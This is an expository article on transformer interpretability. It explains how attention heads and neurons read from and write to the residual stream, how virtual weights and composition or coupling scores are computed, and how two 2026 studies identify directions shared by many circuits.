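# Residual-stream directions shared by many circuits in transformers

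## How transformer components read and write one common vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Its attention heads and neurons are connected only through the residual stream. Each reads its input from the stream and adds its output back, so every later component can use what an earlier one added.

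Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. It usually describes a behaviour in terms of a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the network's components that is responsible for that behaviour. All the circuits in a model use the same residual stream, and components from several circuits may share some directions in it. To find these shared directions, we need to know exactly what each component writes to the stream and reads from it.

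The terms "read" and "write" come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021), which rewrote the standard transformer equations in an equivalent form. A component reads when it multiplies the stream by one of its own matrices, which removes nothing from the stream, and writes when it adds a vector to the stream. The paper worked with toy models of at most two layers, but the algebra also applies to larger ones.

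### The stream as a sum

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual specimen. Its stream is 768 numbers wide. It has twelve layers, and each layer holds twelve attention heads followed by a block of 3,072 neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position i, on arrival at some layer, as

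x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i)

where emb(t_i) is the embedding vector of the token at that position, pos(i) is a vector for the position itself, and the sum runs over the write Δ_c(i) of every component c in the layers before. The equation is exact, apart from constant bias vectors that one can fold into the other terms. When GPT-2 small reaches its output, the sum has one token embedding, one positional vector, 144 head writes and 36,864 neuron writes. Some newer models, among them the Pythia family, bring position in through the attention computation instead and have no pos(i) term.

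The stream does no processing of its own, so what a component writes stays there until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Certain neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they cancelled whatever they detected. The researchers compared this to memory management, but noted that such neurons might delete information only in some contexts.

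### What a head and a neuron read and write

An attention head uses four weight matrices to move information between token positions. It multiplies the stream at the current position i by W_Q to get a "query" of 64 numbers, and the stream at every position j up to i by W_K to get a "key" of the same length. The attention score of position j is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by √64. A softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one. The head then multiplies the stream at each position j by W_V to get a 64-number "value", averages the values using the weights A_ij, and multiplies the result by W_O. It adds the resulting vector of 768 numbers to the stream at position i.

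| Object | Size in GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 each | read the stream into the head |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | writes from the head to the stream |
| QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | scores pairs of positions |
| OV matrix, W_O W_V | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | maps what the head reads to what it writes |
| Neuron read direction r | 768 numbers | sets the neuron's input |
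| Neuron write direction w | 768 numbers | receives the neuron's output |

The four matrices affect the rest of the model only in pairs. The score of position j is x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j / √64, so the QK matrix alone determines where the head attends. The head's write is Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V)x_j, so once the attention weights are fixed, the OV matrix determines what the head moves. Wang stores the first three matrices transposed, as 768 × 64, and therefore writes the same QK matrix as W_QW_Kᵀ. Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as one block: the model concatenates their results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one slice per head and summing the heads' separate writes gives exactly the same result.

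The OV matrix has 768 rows and columns, but it compresses its input to 64 numbers, which gives the rank limit in the table. A head therefore reads values from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional stream and writes to another of at most 64, generally a different one. Two heads can easily use subspaces that barely overlap.

A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its read direction, a = r·x, applies a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds g(a)w to the stream at the same position, where w is its write direction. Its output is therefore always a multiple of w. Many later models use gated MLPs, which read the stream with two matrices, the gate and the up projection, instead of one (*The Geometry of Learning*, 2026). Each neuron in a gated MLP has two read directions but still only one write direction.

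The embedding matrix, at the start of the network, only writes to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix, at the end, only reads from it, turning the final stream into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

### Virtual weights

No weight matrix in a transformer connects a component in layer 2 to one in layer 9. But the residual stream that reaches layer 9 is a sum that includes the layer-2 component's output unaltered, and the layer-9 component begins by multiplying that sum by its input matrix. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the layer-2 component's direct contribution to the result is the later component's input matrix times the earlier one's output matrix, applied to whatever the earlier component computed. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the two matrices a virtual weight. It acts like a connection between the two components,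 however many layers separate them.

In a three-dimensional example, the residual stream holds (1, 0, 2), and a neuron with write direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) fires with strength 5. It adds (3, 4, 0), so the stream becomes (4, 4, 2). A later neuron with read direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) takes the dot product of that direction with the stream, which the write has raised from 0.8 to 5.6. For another later neuron, with read direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), the dot product is 0.8 both before and after the write. Both results can be calculated in advance from the virtual weights, which are the dot products of the write direction with each read direction. The first virtual weight is 0.96, so the first reading rises by 5 × 0.96 = 4.8, and the second is zero, so the second reading stays the same. If ten layers in between had together added (0, 0, −7) to the stream, neither reading would differ, because both read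 directions are zero in the third coordinate.

The virtual weight between two neurons is a single number, as in this example, but between two heads it is a 768 × 768 matrix. The composition score of the 2021 framework summarizes the size of that matrix in one number.

This depends on the residual connection, the rule that a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Without that rule, the output of layer 2 would reach layer 9 only after every layer between had transformed it, and the product of the two layers' weight matrices alone would not describe anything the network computes. The mHC architecture (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) partly departs from the rule by keeping four parallel streams and learning which of them each sublayer reads and writes. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports fairly consistent routing in one trained model. At a given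 sublayer, on average 87 per cent of the tokens in a sequence had the same dominant stream for reading, and about 90 per cent had the same one for writing. The main stream for writing differed from the main stream for reading at 38.4 per cent of the 86 sublayers, though. A virtual weight in such a model would have to include the routing.

Even in an ordinary transformer, a virtual weight describes only the direct path from one component's write to another's read. The nonlinear steps (the softmax in a head and the function g in a neuron) stay inside the components, as in the transformer graph defined in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). The weights alone give the connections a model could use, and a large virtual weight does not mean that the two components are ever active together. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore multiplies the inner product of the write and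 read directions by an average over real text that is large only when both components take part on the same tokens.

### Normalisation, and how linear the reading is

Before each attention block and each MLP, GPT-2 passes the stream through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Three of these four steps are the same for every input, so Wang removes them from the analysis by folding them into the weights and biases of the component that reads next. The division by σ cannot be folded in, because σ depends on everything in the stream at that position.

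For the three-number example, we can use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that only divides by the root mean square, which is 1.29 for the stream before the write and 3.46 after it. The first reader's input then rises from 0.62 to 1.62. The second reader's virtual weight was zero, but its input still falls from 0.62 to 0.23 because the stream vector got longer. Reading is therefore linear up to a scale factor that depends on every write. For one reader at one position, this factor is the same for all incoming writes and does not change their ranking, but it makes strengths hard to compare along chains that pass through different layers.

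*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a sharper objection. Adding a vector v to the stream at layer q changes every later MLP output, normalisation and attention pattern, so the stream at a later layer does not equal the old stream plus v, or plus any simple function of v. The note adds that the activations of any network can be written as a sum of layer outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest, so the sum by itself proves little. The first point is correct, and it means that virtual weights cannot predict the total effect of a write. The second is less damaging here. In a transformer the earlier layers also have weight one, which gives them a direct path forward that a weight of zero would not, and virtual weights describe only this direct path. Anything found by multiplying weights therefore needs to be checked on the running model.

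### Directions, features and superposition

Nothing in the architecture makes the individual coordinates of the stream meaningful. One could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, rotate every reading and writing matrix to match, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates. The learned gains in layer normalisation break this symmetry only slightly. The rotation leaves virtual weights unchanged, which is one reason to work with them instead of individual coordinates. Yet trained models have some odd coordinates, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model with a stream 1,280 wide. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared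 from the stream and the models learned equally well. They provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter separately. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards makes no difference under plain gradient descent, but yields a different model under Adam. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), the odd coordinates generally help to predict common tokens.

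The unit of analysis is therefore a direction, meaning a unit vector in the stream's space, and the stream's projection onto it measures how much of it is present. A direction is a feature when that amount tracks some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation as linear when it is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

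A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, since the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.036. Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. In the 2022 experiments, small networks had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They could do this because rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear output can filter out weak noise. The residual stream of a real transformer is under similar pressure.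 GPT-2 small, for example, has 48 neurons for every dimension of its stream. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, which means that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemanticity.

If features outnumber dimensions, no choice of axes can separate them all. A common way to try to recover them from activations is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network with two matrices. The encoder takes a stream vector and computes a list of non-negative strengths, usually many times longer than the stream is wide. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the use of many strengths at once, so each activation is approximated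 by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and the dictionary depends on the text and settings used in training. Other methods choose directions by their effect on the output. Each J-lens vector, for example, gives the direction that most raises the model's tendency to say a particular token. SAEs fit the read-and-write scheme well. Wang points out that the encoder reads the stream through one linear map and the decoder writes back through another, so one can score a learned feature against a head or a neuron with the same products of weights.

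## What makes a direction shared

A virtual weight describes the connection between one writer and one reader. A direction is shared when many components, from more than one circuit, write to it and read from it. To apply this definition, we have to decide which components count as users, how to add them up, and whether to look at the weights or at the running model. Two studies from 2026 made very different choices. Wang looked for "global communication bands", a few directions on which the attention heads of a whole model concentrate their weights. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models and proposed that the J-lens vectors, each tied to one word or piece of a word, act as a "broadcast format that many circuits read from and write to".

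### Strength and breadth

Let X_i be the weight matrix of component i, with one column for each stream direction that it reads or writes. For a unit direction v, the share of the component's weight along v is

c_i = ‖X_iᵀv‖² / ‖X_i‖²

where ‖X_i‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of X_i. The share lies between 0 and 1. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, one component's shares add up to 1, so in a stream of width d the average share is 1/d.

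The sum of c_i over all components is the total strength with which the model uses v. A total of 3 could come from three components that use nothing else, or from thirty components that each give v a tenth of their weight. To tell these cases apart, we can calculate the effective number of users:

(Σ c_i)² / Σ c_i²

If k components have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is k. If those k shares are unequal, the result is smaller. Economists use the same formula to count the effective number of firms in a market.

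Strength and breadth can rank directions differently, as an invented example shows. A stream is seven numbers wide and has eight components. Three use only the direction u. Each of the other five has two columns of equal length, one along a direction w and one along a private direction that no other component uses. These seven directions are at right angles to one another, so they span the stream.

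| Direction | Shares of the eight components | Total strength | Effective users |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | three of 1, five of 0 | 3 | 3 |
| w | three of 0, five of 1/2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each private direction | one of 1/2, seven of 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of all seven | eight of 1/7 | 1.14 | 8 |

For w, the calculation is 2.5² / (5 × 0.25) = 5. A search for the strongest direction picks u, although five of the eight components do not use it, while a search for the broadest of the seven directions picks w.

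The equal mixture in the last row has the highest possible number of users, but each share is only 1/7, which is what a random direction gets on average. In a real model, too, almost any direction gets a tiny share from almost every component, so breadth is informative only for directions that are stronger than chance, or after we discard shares that random directions often reach. Gurnee and colleagues measured strength using a threshold of this kind, and measured breadth separately by finding which candidate direction each neuron matched best.

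Wang ranks directions by total strength, counting every matrix equally regardless of the size of its weights. The paper describes the top ten as the bands "that most heads share", but ranking by total strength does not guarantee that most heads share them. In the eight-component example, this ranking would put u first. Counting the effective users of each band would show how widely it is shared.

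### Many components or many circuits

The number of users also depends on what we count as a component. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, researchers commonly treat each attention head and each MLP block as one component, but some recent work uses single neurons or SAE features. If every neuron in one MLP block of GPT-2 small reads a direction, that direction has one user if we count blocks and 3,072 if we count neurons.

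The components that use a direction can all belong to one circuit. For example, one circuit in GPT-2 small uses about two dozen attention heads to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". If ten of those heads used the same direction, it might still serve only this one behaviour. To show that circuits share a direction, we need evidence that at least two behaviours depend on it.

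Even then, the two circuits may have components in common. If they share a head, they also share every direction that head uses, so finding the same direction in both circuits adds little to the fact that they share the head. A shared direction is more interesting when the circuits are made of different components.

Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by the strength of their couplings. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and two of the three heads that supply the name in sentences like the one about Mary. Parts of two circuits are therefore close together in the weights. But the grouping does not identify a direction that these heads share, and copying was the only capability Wang tested by intervention.

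Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-lens vector for France with the one for China while the model completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to the correct ones for China. This is the kind of evidence the definition requires, but the swap alone does not identify the components behind each answer, so it does not show how far the three circuits overlap.

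### Available connections and actual traffic

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* defines the edges of its graph as possible pathways, since weights show only which connections are available. Even if many heads can read a direction, they may not use it on a particular text, either because nothing writes to it or because they attend to other positions.

Strong connections between neurons appear to be used. Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which the earlier neuron's write direction and the later one's read direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of paired neurons was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This does not prove that the earlier neuron drives the later one, since both could be responding to the same words.

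A direction can also be active on an input without affecting the behaviour in question. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish with various tasks, and found "Spanish" among the top J-lens readings about equally often in all of them. They then replaced the vector for Spanish with the one for French. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. To count the users of a direction on a given input, we therefore have to change the direction and see which outputs change, rather than count every task in which it is active.

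### Read by many, written by many, or both

Some directions have one writer and many readers. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang found that the heads and neurons of every layer read the token embedding more strongly than chance. The unembedding matrix is the opposite case, a single component that reads what every layer writes. Heads in the first two layers mostly send output to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive input from many earlier ones.

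In the extreme case, components can write to a direction that no component reads. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so components that read through it receive nothing written along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Wang deletes this part of every write before scoring.

A total that pools readers and writers hides such differences. Wang's total counts a head's three reading matrices and one writing matrix equally, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small contribute 432 reading matrices and 144 writing matrices. A direction could therefore get a high total even if almost no heads wrote to it. Wang's glossary defines the bands as the directions that most components read and write, but we would need separate totals for reading and writing to confirm this.

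Layer order also matters, because a component can read only what an earlier one wrote. If all the readers of a direction come before all its writers, none of these components can communicate through it. Gurnee and colleagues examined reading and writing separately, layer by layer. Within the middle layers, where the J-lens gives meaningful results, neurons read J-lens vectors most strongly near the beginning and write to them most strongly near the end. The researchers suggest that many components read these vectors as soon as they carry meaningful content, and that much of the later writing prepares the output. If so, total counts of readers and writers overstate how many pairs can communicate through these vectors.

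### One direction, a subspace, or a common format

Components may also share a small subspace, such as a plane, without sharing any direction in it. If one head writes along one axis of a plane and another reads along the perpendicular axis, both use the plane but the virtual weight between them is zero. Sharing a subspace is therefore a weaker condition than sharing a direction. Singling out one direction in a plane may also be arbitrary, because when the heads together use every direction in it equally, any two perpendicular axes describe it equally well. Wang removed two bands at once, so the result of that test applies to the plane they span and not to each band separately.

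Gurnee and colleagues study a much larger set of directions, with one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary. Together these vectors may span the whole residual stream, and saying that components share the whole stream would mean little. The J-space is narrower because it contains only the activations that can be built from a few of these vectors, typically 25 or fewer. The circuits would share a way of encoding concepts. For example, a circuit that finds capitals could take the vector for France or the vector for China as input and work the same way with either, even if each vector were active on only a small part of ordinary text.

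A search for the strongest directions could miss a common format that is spread evenly over most of the stream. A component that reads all 768 directions of a stream equally has a share of 1/768 in each, which is the chance level. With such a format, the totals would be almost flat, so the absence of a strong band would not be evidence against a common format.

### Fixed or re-expressed from layer to layer

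What a component writes to the residual stream stays there, so a direction can in principle carry the same information through every layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) relies on this to add a new circuit to a trained model. One added component writes along a chosen direction, and an added MLP unit in a later layer reads that direction and raises the score of a chosen token. According to the paper, the direction passes unchanged through the layers in between because the model's layers all work in the same subspace, which leaves about 580 of the 768 dimensions free.

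This shows what the stream allows, but a component may still read a concept along one direction and write it along another for later layers to use. Gurnee and colleagues account for this by calculating a separate set of J-lens vectors for each layer. An older method, the logit lens, uses the same unembedding directions at every layer. The two methods gave similar readings in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the readings diverged, and the J-lens readings were easier to interpret.

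Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens vectors of different layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end. They compared the similarities among the vectors within each layer, so two layers would count as identical even if one's vectors were a rotated copy of the other's. The relations among concepts are therefore stable across the middle block, but the direction of each concept could still change from layer to layer.

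The number of users depends on whether we count fixed directions or follow a concept from layer to layer. Suppose six early components use direction a for France, one neuron copies the information from a to direction b, and six later components use b. If we count fixed directions, a and b have seven users each, including the neuron. If we follow the concept, it has thirteen users. The second count is closer to what we want to know about France, but it depends on matching a and b correctly.

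### The two uses side by side

| Choice | Wang's bands | Gurnee and colleagues' format |
|---|---|---|
| Strength or breadth | total strength | both, measured separately for neurons |
| Components or circuits | all heads pooled; one behaviour tested | many components; several behaviours tested |
| Available or in use | available connections, then deletion | available connections, plus swaps on particular prompts |
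| Read or written | pooled | measured separately |
| Size of the object | ten bands, of which two are tested together | one vector per vocabulary token, a few active at a time |
| Fixed or re-expressed | the same directions at every layer | new vectors at every layer |

Wang starts with the weights of the heads and the embedding and unembedding matrices, leaving out the neurons, and asks which directions they use most. Gurnee and colleagues instead start with a set of directions chosen for their average effect on the model's output over a thousand prompts, and ask whether the weights favour that set over others. A model could easily have both a few strong bands that carry information about position and a large shared format for concepts, and finding one would neither confirm nor rule out the other.

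## Scoring one writer against one reader from the weights

To find directions that many components share, we first need to know how strongly each writer can affect each reader. Two attention heads have three virtual weights between them, because a head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values.

### Three ways for one head to feed another

Call the earlier head the writer and the later head the reader. At position i the writer adds W_OV u_i to the stream, where u_i is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors it has read. The stream that reaches the reader is therefore x_i = y_i + W_OV u_i, where y_i is everything that came from elsewhere. The reader scores positions i and j by x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, divided by √64. If we substitute the sum for x_i and x_j and leave out the √64, the score has four terms:

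y_iᵀ W_QK y_j + y_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV) u_j + u_iᵀ (W_QKᵀ W_OV)ᵀ y_j + u_iᵀ (W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV) u_j

Here W_QK belongs to the reader and W_OV to the writer. The first term does not involve the writer. In the second term the writer's output enters the reader's keys, and in the third it enters the reader's queries. The writer's output also enters the reader's values, which do not appear in the score, through the product of the two heads' OV matrices.

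| Name | Product, reader first | What the writer changes in the reader |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_QK W_OV | the keys, and so which positions match a query |
| Q-composition | W_QKᵀ W_OV | the queries, and so what the head looks for |
| V-composition | W_OV W_OV | the values, and so what the head moves |

The transpose in the Q case is easy to omit by mistake. One line in the main text of Wang's paper leaves it out, but the derivation in the appendix and the original definition by Elhage and colleagues both include it. The last of the four terms, in which the writer contributes to both the keys and the queries, needs no separate score, because Wang proves that its normalised size never exceeds either the K or the Q coupling. In GPT-2 small it is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

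Induction shows what K-composition is for. An early head attends to the previous token and writes a trace of it at the current position. A later head reads these traces into its keys and looks for the current token. It therefore attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of that token, and copies what stands there. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found only this kind of composition to be significant, between one head in the first layer and several in the second. (A software bug affected their original diagram of the scores, and the paper now carries a corrected one.)

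In V-composition, by contrast, both heads move information, so together they act like one additional head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

### The coupling coefficient

Each of these products is a large matrix. To compare pairs, we need its size relative to the matrices that went into it:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

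The reader takes in the stream through the matrix R, the writer adds to it through the matrix W, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, W is the writer's OV matrix, R is the reader's W_QK, W_QKᵀ or W_OV, and C is the composition score of 2021. Wang uses the same formula for every other kind of pair and calls it the coupling coefficient. For two neurons, it reduces to the absolute cosine between the write direction and the read direction. Doubling all of a component's weights does not change C. Neither does rotating a head's 64 internal coordinates, which has no effect on the stream.

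A singular value decomposition helps to explain what C measures. It breaks any matrix into a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and a gain for each match. Let p_k be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its k-th input direction, q_l the share that belongs to the writer's l-th output direction, and θ_kl the angle between these two directions. Then

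C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Since the p_k sum to 1 and so do the q_l, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the directions that carry most of the writer's output are close to the directions the reader responds to most.

For example, suppose a writer has two output directions, e₁ with gain 2 and e₂ with gain 1. The squared gains are 4 and 1, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The reader has a single input direction, 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₃. Its squared cosine with e₁ is 0.36 and with e₂ it is zero, so

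C² = 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288

and C is about 0.54. The definition gives the same result directly. RW has the entries 1.2 and 0, so its squared size is 1.44, and dividing by 1 × 5 gives 0.288. If the writer and the reader had random orientations in the stream of GPT-2 small, C² would average 1/768, or 0.0013. The pair in the example is about 221 times above that.

C can reach 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. Heads usually spread their gain over many directions, which limits their scores. If a writer and a reader both used the same 64 dimensions with equal gains, they would match perfectly, but C² would be 1/64 and C only 0.125. If both used all 768 dimensions equally, the reader would receive everything the writer wrote, but C² would be exactly at the chance level. C therefore measures how selectively two components are matched, and it can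 be low even when a lot of information could pass between them.

The reader's matrix for K-composition is W_QK, not W_K alone. A head may have key directions that its queries never match, and these have no effect on where it attends. Their gain in W_QK is close to zero, so they hardly affect the score.

These scores take little compute. For K-composition, ‖RW‖² involves the product W_QᵀW_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices come from the reader and the last two from the writer. Multiplying W_K by W_O first gives a 64 × 64 matrix, and the rest of the calculation needs only matrices of that size. This cuts the work per pair by a factor of 144 in GPT-2 small. Wang computed the complete map of that model in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and the map of Pythia-6.9B in 11 minutes.

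### Folding in the normalisation weights

A component reads the stream only after layer normalisation, so the matrix R must include the fixed part of that step. If M is the component's own reading matrix, γ the list of learned gains and 1 the vector of ones, Wang replaces M by

M diag(γ) (I − 11ᵀ/d)

Read from right to left, this expression subtracts the mean, multiplies each coordinate by its gain, and then applies M. C does not include the learned constant or the division by the standard deviation.

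The gains can change a score considerably. In the example above, suppose that normalisation doubles the first coordinate before the reader receives it, and ignore the subtraction of the mean. The effective read direction is then 1.2e₁ + 0.8e₃. Its squared cosine with e₁ rises from 0.36 to 0.69, so C² rises from 0.288 to 0.55.

Wang subtracts the mean from every write, which leaves the product RW unchanged but excludes from ‖W‖ the part of W that no component can read.

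### Two baselines

To judge whether a score is high, we need something to compare it with. Wang uses two baselines, which answer different questions.

The first baseline keeps the gains of both components and rotates one of them at random. The average of C² over all rotations is exactly 1/d, whatever the gains are. The spread around that average does depend on them:

Var(C²) = 2 (Σp_k² − 1/d)(Σq_l² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

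The sums of squares are large when a component concentrates its gain on a few directions, so scores between neurons vary widely by chance, while scores between heads vary very little. Subtracting 1/d from C² and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score z, which shows whether training has oriented the pair at all. Wang calls a pair avoidant if it scores far below chance, meaning that the reader's directions are closer to perpendicular to the writer's than random directions would be.

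A weak connection can have a large z. In GPT-2 small, the trained pair L4H7 and L8H10 (head 7 of layer 4 and head 10 of layer 8, counting from zero) scores 15.7, far outside anything that random rotation produces, but its C² is only about 1.4 times the chance level. The score is large because one standard deviation is only about 1/36 of the chance level, so perfectly perpendicular subspaces would score −36.

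The second baseline compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind. Wang groups the head pairs by type of composition and by the number of layers between writer and reader. Each pair then gets the score

(C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median is that of its group and MAD is the median absolute deviation from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. Medians matter here because strong connections would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so hide themselves. When Wang used means and standard deviations instead, 61 per cent of the selected connections disappeared.

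GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the writer is in an earlier layer than the reader. Each pair has three scores, which makes 28,512 scores. With so many tests, some pairs will look exceptional by chance. Wang controls for this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to each type of composition. Wang converts the scores into p-values and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the last p-value that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank, and selects all the pairs up to that point. On average, at most 5 per cent of the selected pairs should be false discoveries.

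That guarantee depends on the baseline, which assumes that most pairs in a group have no special connection and that their scores follow a bell curve. A false discovery here is a pair that belongs to the ordinary bulk of its group, so the 5 per cent figure does not measure how many selected pairs do anything useful in the running model.

### The census of seven models

The table gives the shares of head pairs that Wang measured at least two standard deviations above the random-rotation baseline and at least two below it in seven models.

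| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

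In an untrained model, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs lie that far out on either side. Training therefore orients the large majority of head pairs in every model, and almost nine in ten in GPT-2 small. These pairs need not all work together, because the baseline treats all 768 dimensions as equally likely to be used. If every head put a little extra weight on the same few directions, nearly all pairs would score above chance, including pairs with unrelated functions. We would therefore expect such high percentages if many heads shared some directions, but the percentages do not identify those directions.

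Avoidant pairs outnumber coupled ones only in V-composition, where they make up at least half of all pairs in every model. This fits the two-layer model of 2021, which had no significant V-composition. Wang does not determine the reason.

In GPT-2 small, neurons in later layers read the token embedding more strongly. The share of neurons scoring above chance exceeds the share scoring below by 8 percentage points in the first layer and by 88 in the last. Heads in the second and third layers read the positional embedding, while almost all other heads score below chance on it.

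### The strongest connections between heads

Using the second baseline, Wang selects 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head connections in GPT-2 small, or 3.7 per cent. The procedure keeps about 115,000 of 1.5 million in Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B.

The selected connections in GPT-2 small often span many layers. Of the head pairs one layer apart, 6.4 per cent have at least one selected connection, compared with 12.5 per cent of those eleven layers apart. Each distance has its own baseline, so this means that long-range pairs include more outliers, not that they score higher on average. The early heads that write to many later ones do not connect equally to all later layers. In the census against random rotation, the heads of the first layer couple strongly to the last two layers of heads and to the unembedding matrix, but mostly not to the next seven layers.

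The map also recovers the wiring of induction. Wang used the models' behaviour to identify five induction heads in GPT-2 small and looked up their strongest K-composition writers. For all five, the top writer was L4H11, a head already known to attend to the previous token. The scores used no information about behaviour, so this is good evidence that the strongest couplings can correspond to a working circuit. Removing the larger group of heads around these five from the model also stops most of its copying. But one would most expect the method to succeed on induction, because it is the best-understood circuit in these models and depends heavily on K-composition between heads.

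### Connections between neurons

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form a few thousand pairs, but its 36,864 neurons form about 623 million. Most of these pairs are indistinguishable from random directions. A small number are far from random:

| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

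Most pairs of heads differ from chance, often only modestly. Among neurons, by contrast, only about one pair in 4,400 has a cosine above 0.2, but at a cosine of 0.5 the squared coupling is 192 times the chance level. The other six models have between 376 and 6,001 pairs this strong. The number does not simply grow with model size, since Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 out of about 133 billion pairs.

Wang also ranked the neurons that write to the induction heads of GPT-2 small. Many of the strongest are in the same layer as L4H11. But four of the five induction heads are each among the three heads in their layer that couple least to neurons, so they appear to take most of their input from other heads.

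### When the connections appear in training

Wang repeated the census on published copies of the Pythia models from many stages of training. In Pythia-160m, 61 per cent of K-composition pairs and 73 per cent of Q-composition pairs were already above chance after 1,000 steps, and none were below. By step 4,000, 17 per cent of K-composition pairs were below chance, and by the end of training 27 per cent were.

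For V-composition, the share below chance rose from 7 per cent at step 1,000 to 45 per cent at step 4,000 and 63 per cent at the end of training. In Pythia-2.8B, the share below chance rose from zero to 9 and then 50 per cent, while the share above chance fell from 56 to 27 per cent.

Wang concludes that training produces coupling first and avoidance later. The order is the same in both models, although V-composition in the smaller one shows some avoidance from the first checkpoint. The heads may all come to use the same prominent directions at first, then separate to limit interference. The census alone cannot test this explanation, because it records only the scores of pairs.

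### Whether the score should count gains

C gives more weight to directions with large gains. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this a weakness, because one or two dominant directions can determine the score of a pair of heads that otherwise hardly overlap. They also found that C changes substantially depending on how the weights are prepared, such as whether the normalisation is folded in.

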